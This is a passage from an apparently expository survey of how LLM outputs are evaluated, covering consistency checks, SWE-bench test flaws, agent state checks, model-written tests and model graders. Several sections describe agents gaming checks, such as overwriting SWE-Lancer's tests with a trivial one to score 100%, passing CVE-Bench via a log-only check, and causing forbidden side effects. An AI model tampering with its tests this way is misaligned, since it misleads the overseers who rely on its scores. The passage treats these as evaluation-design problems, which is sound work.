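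The grouping again depends on a grader. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups replies by embedding similarity instead, with a cut-off of 0.75 that native speakers helped to choose. With either method, the entropy is too high if equivalent replies are put into different groups, and too low if the method groups together replies that differ in a small but important way, such as a changed dose in a page of medical advice.

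A single score for a long reply doesn't show which of its claims are doubtful. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) therefore checks each claim against 25 other samples, records whether each sample supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and calculates the entropy of the 25 verdicts. A claim would score zero whether all the samples supported it or all contradicted it, so a tester should also look at the verdicts.

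### Why a violation rate is not a failure rate

Suppose a model treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It will wrongly classify 1900 as a leap year even if the tester rephrases the question, adds irrelevant detail or asks it many times. The model passes all of these checks because its answers agree with each other.

This can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a tester asks each system 1,000 questions, each in two phrasings, which gives 2,000 answers per system.

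| | Behaviour | Violation rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | Wrong on 100 questions in both phrasings, with the same wrong answer | 0% | 10% |
| System B | Wrong on 100 questions in one phrasing only | 10% | 5% |

System B fails half as often but looks far worse. If the relation is valid and the comparison is always correct, each pair that violates the relation contains at least one wrong answer, so a violation rate of v implies a failure rate of at least v/2 across the answers tested. The violation rate gives no upper limit on the failure rate, so a developer can't use consistency checks alone to show that failures are rare.

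Cho and colleagues could measure how often their relations missed wrong answers because their source inputs came from datasets with known answers. The clearest figures are for the task with three possible labels, where a program could compare answers exactly. In 23% of those tests, the first answer was wrong but the relation held. In another 6%, the first answer was wrong and the relation was violated. The tests therefore missed about four out of five wrong first answers.

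The violation rate can also be higher than the failure rate on ordinary questions. In a later version of *MORTAR*, GPT-5 answered 5.8% of the original questions wrongly but had a violation rate of 20.7%. Some of those violations were false alarms, and the shuffled conversations were probably harder to follow than the originals.

Repeated sampling also misses errors that a system makes consistently. Tan and colleagues collected wrong answers for which 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original. They used AUROC to measure how well semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated errors. The poor result is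 largely due to how the team selected the errors, since answers whose meaning never varies have almost no semantic entropy.

More worryingly, repeated errors are common. Among the Qwen and Llama models tested, errors that varied between outputs were much rarer in larger models, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If newer models follow this pattern, consistency checks will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

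Terragni recommends running a fixed set of relations whenever the model or prompt changes, and watching for a change in the violation rate. This takes little effort and can reveal that an update has broken something. A fall in the rate is harder to interpret, because the new version may be more accurate or may repeat its mistakes more consistently. Labelling a random sample of the outputs that passed, before and after the update, would help distinguish the two.

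## Program-run checks for generated code and actions

Testers can run the code that a language model writes and check the result. For example, a test can call a leap-year function with 1900 and require the answer "no". If the function gets 1900 wrong, the test fails even if the model makes the same mistake every time. Consistency checks miss such repeated mistakes. Testers can check agents, which are language models that act through software tools, in the same way. After an agent books a flight, a program can look for the booking in the airline's database. These checks are easy to repeat, but they are partial oracles because they cover only the inputs and the parts of the result that somebody thought to check.

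### How tests judge a patch

A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. Programmers call the line that makes the comparison an assertion.

Much of the evidence on how well program-run checks work comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a problem that a user reported (an issue) and a developer fixed with a patch, a set of changes to the code. The model gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own patch. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. The tests in the first set failed before the developer's fix and passed afterwards, so they check whether the model's patch solves the problem. The tests in the second set passed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the model's patch has broken anything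 else. The model's patch must pass every test in both sets.

The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject other fixes that are correct and accept ones that are wrong.

One benchmark task, from the charting library seaborn, was to make a function that fits curves to points (x, y) handle missing values. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch from an IBM agent that removes the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists differ in length. The patch passed the benchmark's test, which only used data with values missing from both x and y. But if one of five points lacks only its x value, four x values and five y values remain, and the function stops with an error instead of handling the missing value.

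The opposite error, a false positive, occurs in a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue asked for pylint's diagrams to show type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's patch happened to add a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and the tests import that function by name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many valid solutions therefore fail with an import error. The tests never examine the diagrams these solutions produce.

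### Wrong patches that pass

To find more patches like the seaborn one, Yu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write extra tests for two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks that engineers had screened for OpenAI to remove unfair tests). They ran the new tests on agents' patches that had passed the original tests and on the developer's patch, which served as the trusted second program for differential testing. Where the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests were too weak. EvalPlus (2023) had already strengthened the tests for short programming problems by automatically altering their inputs, for example by repeating an item in a list.

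The team found weak tests in 23 Lite tasks and 26 Verified tasks. On those tasks, 28.4% of the 599 passing patches in Lite were wrong, as were 15.7% of the 584 in Verified. The shares for each full benchmark are lower because these figures cover only tasks with tests known to be weak.

The software that read the test logs also had bugs, such as misreading the names of tests whose log entries ran over two lines. Correcting it exposed 64 wrong passes in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests had also caught. Altogether, Yu and colleagues found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had passed.

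Scores changed only slightly, but enough to change rankings. The leading agent on Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, into a tie with the agent that had been second. The true number of wrong passes is probably higher, since the method finds an error only if one of the new tests triggers it.

### Correct patches that fail

In its audit, OpenAI looked for tests that reject correct patches in 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation detail, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, the description of one task from the mathematics library SymPy covered one bug, but its tests came from a patch that fixed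 three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full 500, and OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks outside its sample. Selecting tasks that a model often fails is a good way to find overly strict tests, which cause failures, but a poor way to find weak tests, which make a task easier to pass.

Overly strict tests can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the issue didn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. Passing that task is therefore weak evidence that the model could solve a similar problem it had never seen.

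OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each, judging 200 to be broken. A parallel review with five engineers per task found 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

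This second audit covered both kinds of error. In 9.4% of all tasks, weak tests were the problem the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The other problems were mainly overly strict tests and unclear or misleading descriptions. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the total could be higher.

### Patches that maintainers would reject

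Passing the tests is also a lower standard than the one software projects apply. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compares the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026; "PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes). It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches for tasks from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

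The maintainers, who were not told who wrote each patch, also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had accepted years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate became 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below test pass rates. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

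Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, but the maintainers rejected others for poor style. Passing a working patch with poor style is a test error if the patch has to be acceptable to the project, but not if it only has to work. Testers must decide which standard applies when they write the criterion, as they must for human labels.

METR also estimated the opposite error, in which tests reject a valid patch. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for one issue, or 3.7%. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval extends to about 19%. OpenAI's much higher figure is compatible with this estimate because OpenAI selected tasks that a model often failed and counted those whose tests could reject correct patches, while METR counted only issues where the tests had rejected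 a valid patch written by an agent.

### Checking the final state

The usual check on an agent's actions compares the final state of its environment with the state that success should produce. This state may be the rows of a database, the files on a disk or the contents of a web page. The check accepts any sequence of actions that reaches the right state.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them judge outcomes. Their checklist has three rules for state checks. The accepted states should include every outcome that counts as success. The check should cover both what should change and what should stay the same. An agent should be unlikely to reach an accepted state through trivial or random changes.

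τ-bench, which simulates customer service, breaks the last rule. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the check requires an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing at all also leaves the database unchanged, and therefore scores 38%. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

State checks can also mark a task as failed when the agent completed it. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, and many of its checks for the Chrome browser look for particular elements in the code of live websites. When the websites changed, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks broke, and one leading agent's score on them came out 28 percentage points too low.

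The timing of the check matters too. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of simulated robot tasks, reports that some benchmarks stop as soon as the checker's condition holds, so a robot can get credit for merely passing through the accepted state. These benchmarks never record whether the robot would have stayed there.

Testers can catch the worst of these faults with two trial runs per task. An agent that does nothing should fail, and a known correct solution should pass. These runs reveal completely broken checks but don't measure error rates. Zhu and colleagues recommend including an automatic solver with a benchmark to show that its tasks are set up correctly.

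### Side effects and forbidden means

An agent can make the requested change and still do harm. If a user asks it to cancel one order and it also cancels two others, a check of only the requested order will pass the run. The final-state check in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, therefore also looks for duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. But a database check can't detect a confidential email that the agent sent to a stranger unless the test environment records outgoing mail.

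Other violations leave no trace in the final state. Suppose an agent must keep a minimum reserve in a bank account while it makes payments. If the balance falls below the minimum and then recovers, the final balance is acceptable but the agent has broken the rule. *BizAgentBench* (2026) deals with such cases by checking the history of the run as well as its result. It defines success as

Success = G ∧ P ∧ F

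where ∧ means "and". G is true if the agent achieved the requested outcome, P if it kept the rules along the way, and F if it left protected objects alone and caused no prohibited side effects. The reserve rule belongs to P, and checking it requires the balance after every relevant change. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) similarly requires every check to pass, so that a correct result can't make up for a forbidden action. It also treats a check that nobody wrote as absent, not as passed.

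Checks beyond task completion can change how models compare. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) specifies which changes the user has authorized for each office task. Several models completed most of the tasks but differed sharply in how often they made unauthorized changes.

Requiring a run to pass every check also increases false alarms. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 1% of acceptable runs, and these errors are independent, together they fail 9.6% of acceptable runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Some rules, such as "don't mislead the customer", are hard to write as a program, so testers may have a model grader read the log instead.

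### Passing by defeating the check

An agent can also pass by exploiting the check. CVE-Bench, a test of hacking ability, includes an attack that makes a database pause and extracts information from the length of the delay. The original check only searched the database's log for the pause command. The command can appear there without running, so an agent could pass without carrying out the attack. According to Zhu and colleagues, this flaw inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

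SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on a file system that the agent could change. The password prevented the agent from reading the tests but not from overwriting them. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent could replace them with a test that only checks whether 1 equals 1, and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

Developers can prevent an agent from changing its tests by keeping them out of its reach and adding them after it has finished. They should also compare protected files before and after the run. In a safety test, an attempt to change the tests may be more serious than the failure it conceals, so developers should record it separately.

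### Tests that confirm a bug

Developers increasingly use language models to write tests. A model can produce hundreds of assertions in minutes, but the expected values in those assertions need a source.

Suppose a function treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, and a developer asks a model to write tests for it. If the model works out the expected values by reading the code, it will write a test that requires "yes" for 1900, which was not a leap year. The faulty function will pass this test, and a corrected version will fail it.

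Many test-writing tools make this more likely because they keep only the tests that pass on the current code and repair or discard the rest. A test that requires "no" for 1900 fails on the faulty function, so such a tool would remove the one test that reveals the bug. Keeping only passing tests is reasonable if the code is correct and the aim is to detect later changes in its behaviour, but it does not help determine whether new code is correct.

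Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They inserted small faults, such as a swapped comparison or an altered constant, into 145 past changes to three Python projects. They kept faults that the project's own tests missed but at least one model-written test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each change after seeing only the faulty version. The team ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

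| Faulty code | Correct code | What the test does | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Confirms the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails | Passes | Reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes | Passes | Doesn't distinguish the versions | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails | Fails | Rejects both versions | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In all three projects, tests that confirmed the fault were at least three times as common as tests that revealed it. The table includes the revealing tests only because the researchers kept them; ordinary tools would have discarded them. In one SciPy example, the fault made a function raise an error when called with its default settings, and the generated test passed only if the function raised that error.

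Charoosaei and colleagues also followed the tests as the projects developed, and at the end between 83% and 91% of the confirming tests still accepted their fault. The faults were artificial and the model was small, so the rates may differ for real bugs and stronger models.

### Writing tests without seeing the code

When the code is hidden from the model, its tests catch more faults but still miss most of them. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five language models had written for standard programming tasks, then had the models write tests in different ways. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty program, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone.

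Giving the model both the description and the code improved results by only about two percentage points over giving it the code alone. Asking it to reason step by step or to check its own tests didn't remove the disadvantage either. The number of lines the tests ran doesn't explain the results, because tests written from the description ran over 95% of the lines on average but missed most faults. A test that runs a faulty line won't reveal the fault if it requires the wrong answer.

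The low detection rates partly reflect the choice of faults, because Konstantinou and colleagues kept the hardest one for each task. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly reports that model-written tests detected at most about 30% of faults, even with an explicit specification and inputs that triggered them.

Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues report a more favourable result in *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?* They collected 13,866 assertions from 135 Java projects, all written after September 1, 2024, so that the ten models they tested could not have seen them in training. They removed each assertion and asked the models to write a replacement, given the rest of the test and the code the test calls. The mutation score, which is the share of deliberately inserted faults that the tests detected, averaged 43% with generated assertions,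 45% with the developers' own and 19% with none.

These averages come from only four projects and one model. In three of the four, the generated assertions did worse than the developers', and a high score in the fourth raised the average. Of the 79 generated assertions, 32 didn't compile, 8 were wrong and 39 were correct. The measurement required every test to pass on the existing code, so Molinelli and colleagues discarded the failing assertions before calculating the score. The score therefore shows how well the remaining assertions detect new faults, not whether they would reveal an existing bug.

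In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) took ten real bugs from one Java library and wrote a plain-language requirement for each, based on how developers had fixed it. Five models, given only these requirements and not the library's code, then wrote programs to predict the correct output. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with the researchers' interpretation of the requirement on 89% of test cases on average, and the weakest, Mistral-7B, on 66%. Four of the five models agreed more closely with the requirement than with the library's actual behaviour, which is what a tester wants from an oracle meant to reveal bugs.

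The results probably overstate how well this would work in practice. Ma and Eisty already knew the correct fix when they wrote the requirements, and real requirements are often less complete. The bugs come from Defects4J, a public collection dating from 2014, which the models may have seen in training. Every model also did poorly on a bug that involved counting digits to choose a number type.

A human tester should therefore check the expected values in model-written tests before using them. This takes much less work than reviewing every output, because the tester can reuse a correct assertion on any number of programs. For the leap-year function, the tester only has to confirm once that 1900 should give "no".

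## Model graders: how they reach a verdict and how often they err

A program can check that a leap-year function returns "no" for 1900, but not whether a reply to a worried parent gives safe advice. Testers use a model grader for that, which judges the reply against a written criterion, usually for a fraction of a cent. Some recent graders miss fewer than 1% of failures and others miss nearly a quarter, so testers need to know how a grader works and how well it does on outputs like their own.

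### From an output to a verdict

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, grades each reply against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts part of the benchmark for Japan and includes the grader's prompt. The grader receives a single criterion and the conversation, which ends with the reply under test. It must return an explanation and a "true" or "false" for whether the reply meets the criterion. If the criterion has several parts, the reply must meet all of them, but anything listed after "such as" or "including" is only an example.

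Some criteria describe faults, such as being overly verbose, and carry negative points. For these, "true" means the reply has the fault. The grader's prompt includes examples of such criteria, because a grader that answered whether the reply was good would get the verdict backwards.

A program then adds up the points for the criteria the reply meets and divides the sum by the highest possible total. Suppose a user asks what to do about an unconscious neighbour, and the rubric has four criteria.

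| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +10 | Yes |
| Explains how to position the neighbour | +6 | No |
| Uses plain language | +4 | Yes |
| Recommends giving food or drink | −8 | Yes |

The score is (10 + 4 − 8)/20, or 0.30. HealthBench averages such scores and sets no cut-off, so a tester who wants a failure rate has to choose one. With a cut-off of 0.5, this reply fails. If the grader overlooks the advice about food, the score rises to 0.70 and the reply passes.

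Mistakes in the rubric also affect the score, even when the grader is accurate. In one HealthBench case about an antidepressant, advice to skip or split doses could lose 10 points under one criterion and earn 7 under another. In a second case, a criterion deducted points for telling a caller to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions. Hisada and colleagues' reviewers questioned 67 criteria, and the team traced the problems in about a third of them to the original benchmark.

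Safety graders often make a single judgment instead. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), the grader must answer "harmful" only if a response gives concrete or usable information that materially helps with a harmful request. The grader is prompted to judge what the response supplies and ignore the intent behind the request. Refusals, corrections and general discussion count as safe.

Other graders return a score, which needs a cut-off to become a verdict. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), graders rate danger from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 or more counts as dangerous. People rated 15% of 194 responses as dangerous, while three graders of different sizes rated 32%, 41% and 55% as dangerous. A higher cut-off would lower the graders' rates but might not make their verdicts more accurate, because their agreement with people on which responses were dangerous was close to zero. The two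 human labellers agreed with each other fairly well (kappa 0.66).

### What the grader needs to see

A grader can detect an error only if the evidence is in its prompt or in what it learned during training. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured the effect of missing evidence by showing graders the same outputs with and without the source material.

In one of their cases, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second storey to a house. The system found three passages but replied that they didn't give enough information to answer. The reply sounds careful, and without the passages the grader found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the grader was also given the passages, it flagged the reply, because the first passage gives a price range per square foot.

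For a broader test, the team used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and one minus the false positive rate, which is related to Youden's J by (J + 1)/2. A grader whose verdicts carry no information about the labels scores 0.5. Three graders scored 0.565 to 0.587 when they saw only the claim, and 0.775 to 0.795 when they also saw the document. The most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it scored far lower without the document than the cheapest did with the document.

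On news summaries, the source mainly prevented false alarms. These are the results for individual sentences:

| What the grader saw | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The summary | 93% | 80% |
| The summary and the article | 84% | 31% |
| The summary, the article and a correct reference summary | 93% | 70% |

Adding a correct reference summary therefore made the grader much worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the grader compared the two summaries and flagged accurate sentences that the reference left out. On questions with one right answer, a reference helped. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither source nor reference, 0.852 with the source, and 0.919 with the reference answer. A tester should therefore include a reference when it is the only acceptable answer, and be wary of including one when many answers are acceptable.

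The grader kept 98% of its sensitivity when it saw only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, although false alarms rose slightly. Giving it an unrelated source of similar length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88.

Most of these detailed results come from one grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only 32 of the team's 81 tested predictions met the numerical targets set in advance. The source also made almost no difference on long-document summaries (0.689 without it, 0.700 with it). The comparison on 1,100 claims is stronger evidence because it covers three graders and uses published labels.

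To evaluate an agent, a grader may need the agent's instructions, the policy it must follow and the tools it called. Kumar and colleagues point out that standard grader prompts have no place for these. Without a company's refund policy, for example, a grader can't detect that an agent broke it.

### Prompted models and trained classifiers

A prompted grader is a general language model with the criterion written in its prompt. A trained classifier has learned its criterion from labelled examples. Llama Guard and WildGuard, for example, classify responses as safe or unsafe. Some collections of harmful requests come with a standard grader, such as HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's grader.

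Testers can change a prompted grader's criterion by editing a sentence, but would normally have to retrain a classifier. The definition of harm built into a classifier may also differ from theirs, which may be why OpenAI's Moderation service missed most of the failures in the study by Wan and colleagues. Searching for set phrases takes even less computation, but can miss most unsafe responses. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that such a rule did so, labelling under 1% of all responses unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted as a grader, reached a kappa of 0.86 against a person's labels.

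Many classifiers give a probability that a response is harmful, which the tester can use to send uncertain cases to a stronger model. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examined what this arrangement misses by comparing Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Jev, a commercial grader that returns only probabilities, on 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Each grader could send 19.4% of its verdicts to the stronger model. Llama Guard 3 confidently classified 10.9% of the harmful responses as harmless, Jev 11.2% and WildGuard 12.4%. These figures exclude any mistakes on the uncertain cases, so the total share of misses could be higher.

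A stricter confidence threshold would have cut Jev's confident misses to 1.9%, but the stronger model would then have had to grade 63% of all responses. The three graders also missed many of the same responses, which limits how much a panel of graders can improve on a single one.

### Scoring one output or comparing two

A grader can judge each output separately (absolute grading) or pick the better of two (pairwise grading). OpenAI used pairwise grading for GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional work in 44 occupations. Experts compared deliverables such as reports and spreadsheets without knowing who had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so OpenAI also built a model grader to make the same comparisons.

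Each verdict scored 1 if it preferred the model's work, 0 if it preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement on a comparison is 1 − |H − A|, where H is the expert's score and A is the grader's. The grader's average agreement with experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts. If there were no ties, random verdicts would give 50% agreement, so the grader is about three-quarters of the way from random to expert agreement. The grader couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, partly because it had no internet access and could run only Python.

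Pairwise verdicts can show which of two systems people prefer, but they don't give a failure rate, because both replies may be dangerous or both acceptable. Absolute scores can give one, but they can be imprecise. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), only 40% of the grader's scores were within ten percentage points of a human's, though people came that close to each other just 46.7% of the time.

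### Position, length, style and other biases

Random errors partly cancel out over many outputs, but a systematic bias can keep favouring the same system. In pairwise grading, some models choose the first answer too often, and others the second. If a grader chooses the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the system whose answers always come first will appear to win 60 to 40. The usual remedy is to grade every pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did when they measured helpfulness. If the grader's choice changes with the order, the tester can count the pair as a tie.

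Graders may also favor longer replies. HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of clinicians' questions, has a length-adjusted score, which *InclusionMed* (2026) reports because length can influence automated grading. But longer replies sometimes deserve more points. Replies from the Japanese model LLM-jp 4.1 were less than a third as long as its predecessors', and Hisada and colleagues attribute its lower scores mainly to missing content. Human scores can help separate bias from better content, because a grader is probably biased if its scores rise with length and people's don't.

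A tester can check whether a grader is sensitive to style by reformatting answers without changing their meaning and seeing whether the scores change. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, did this with four graders on a benchmark of 500 questions. They measured the root-mean-square change in score. If four scores change by 0, 0, 1 and 2 points, for example, this is √((0 + 0 + 1 + 4)/4), or about 1.1 points. They also graded everything five times to measure ordinary variation between runs. The effect of reformatting was generally fairly large and varied considerably between graders.

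Feuer and colleagues tried to predict each grader's overall score from its scores on individual criteria. The criterion scores left much of the overall score unexplained, which suggests that something outside the rubric influenced it. This is a reason to ask for a separate verdict on each criterion and let a program combine them, as HealthBench does.

Graders may also favour outputs from their own model family. GDPval's grader runs on GPT-5, and its verdicts matched the experts' less well on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence of self-preference. Experts also agree less with each other about strong models' work, so self-preference may not explain the whole drop. Testers can reduce the risk by using a grader from another developer, or by checking whether a second grader changes the ranking.

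Small changes to the prompt can also affect a grader's verdicts. When Kumar and colleagues showed a grader only an answer, it flagged 20% of correct answers. When they added the question, it flagged 54%, perhaps because it generated its own answer and rejected any that differed. The two prompts also differed in other wording, so the cause is uncertain. However, adding a claim of safety or authority to a harmful response rarely changed Jev's verdict.

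### Measuring bias with a statistical model

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, have proposed a way to measure these biases as part of an ordinary evaluation. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, start with a person and an "autograder", their word for a model grader, who both score answers from systems A and B on a scale from 1 to 10. Their statistical model assumes that a hidden value, φ, lies behind each score:

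φ = β₀ + β₁G + β₂M

G is +1 for the autograder and −1 for the person, and M is +1 for system A and −1 for system B. A negative β₁ means that the autograder is stricter than the person, and a positive β₂ means that system A gets higher scores. The model also estimates nine cut-points, c₁ to c₉, which divide the hidden scale into the ten scores:

P(score ≤ j) = 1 / (1 + e^(φ − cⱼ))

If β₁ is −0.5 and β₀, β₂ and c₅ are all zero, the person gives a score of 5 or lower 38% of the time, and the autograder does so 62% of the time.

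The tester can also add a term for each combination of grader and system, to show whether an autograder favours systems from its own model family, and a term for length, to show whether it favours longer answers. With many graders, the statistical model can estimate both how strict each grader is and the average difference between people and autograders. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect.

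A grader that always scores two points below a person can show low agreement with that person, and so can one that scores erratically, but the two need different remedies. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, but it rose substantially after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average strictness from the scores. Most of the disagreement therefore came from a steady difference that a tester could correct.

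All the examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how biased real graders are. Average strictness also doesn't show which outputs a grader gets wrong, since a grader that misses ten failures and wrongly flags ten acceptable outputs has the same average as one that makes no errors.

### Checking a grader against people

To validate a grader, a tester has people label a random sample of outputs without seeing the grader's verdicts, then compares their labels with the verdicts. The result applies to outputs like those in the sample and may not hold for a new model or a new kind of attack.

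*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a careful check of a model grader. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics judged responses to 159 items without seeing one another's verdicts or the grader's. The study compared each physician's verdicts with a reference made from the other two's, and a fourth physician decided where those two disagreed. This comparison shows how well a qualified person would do on the same test as the grader.

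Their pass mark is less strict. The grader passes if its score is at least the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. The second condition makes a mediocre grader more likely to pass when the sample is smaller, because the interval is wider.

The comparison with physicians doesn't show whether the best grader or the physicians are more accurate. Hisada and colleagues had pairs of physicians judge the same criteria, then settled the disagreements to produce the reference labels. The grader scored 0.851 against this reference, and the physicians scored 0.756 when compared with each other. Against the same reference as the grader, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, but these figures are somewhat inflated because the reference partly consists of their own verdicts.

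### What accuracy and correlation hide

The AI safety organization FAR.AI uses a grader to decide whether models gave real help with weapons or cyberattacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared the grader's verdicts with 600 human labels and found 89.0% agreement. The grader wrongly flagged only 2.3% of acceptable responses but missed 23.6% of failures, and 33% of those in biology. These figures imply that about 41% of the sample were failures. With only 5% failures, the same error rates would have given about 97% agreement, though the grader would still have missed nearly a quarter of the failures.

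A grader can show high agreement with a human when it has learned almost nothing. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small model's risk-type labels matched the author's in 45 of 54 cases, but always choosing the most common label would have matched 44. Kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.27.

Medical benchmarks often use macro F1 to reduce this problem. For each of the two labels, F1 is

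F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of outputs that correctly received the label, FP the number that wrongly received it and FN the number that should have received it but didn't. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, physicians judged that responses met the criterion in 77% of HealthBench verdicts. A grader that always answered "met" would have an accuracy of 77% but a macro F1 of only 0.44.

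Macro F1 still combines misses and false alarms. These two graders each judge 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are failures:

| | Failures missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 10 | 57 | 93.3% | 0.75 | 80% |
| Grader B | 30 | 5 | 96.5% | 0.76 | 40% |

Grader B looks slightly better on both summary measures but misses three times as many failures.

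Correlation can mislead even more, because it measures only whether scores rise and fall together. A grader that found exactly half of every system's failures would rank the systems perfectly. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for trivia answers, on which people agreed with each other 98.5% of the time. Searching each response for the reference answer ranked nine models almost exactly as people did (a correlation of 0.99), although it often disagreed with them about individual answers. Some graders that agreed with people over 90% of the time gave models scores more than ten points away from the human scores.

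Averaging can also hide disagreement among the people who supply the reference. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a benchmark of German tax law, three human graders fully agreed on only 3 of 20 statements. The model grader's scores still had a high rank correlation (0.718) with the average human score. This makes the grader useful for comparing systems, but the correlation is weak evidence that any particular verdict is right.

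### Recent measurements

Graders tend to do best where people agree with each other. The criteria in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, cover facts such as a computed value or a required field. Its grader agreed with people 96.2% of the time, and people agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. *MKA* describes this as 96.4% of the human level, but the grader disagreed with people far more often than people disagreed with each other (3.8% compared with 0.2%).

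*Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) measured agreement on answers to LongMemEval, a question-answering benchmark. In a random sample, the model grader agreed with people about 93% of the time, and two people agreed with each other about as often. Both figures were several points lower on the full set of 125 requests, which included groups beyond the random sample.

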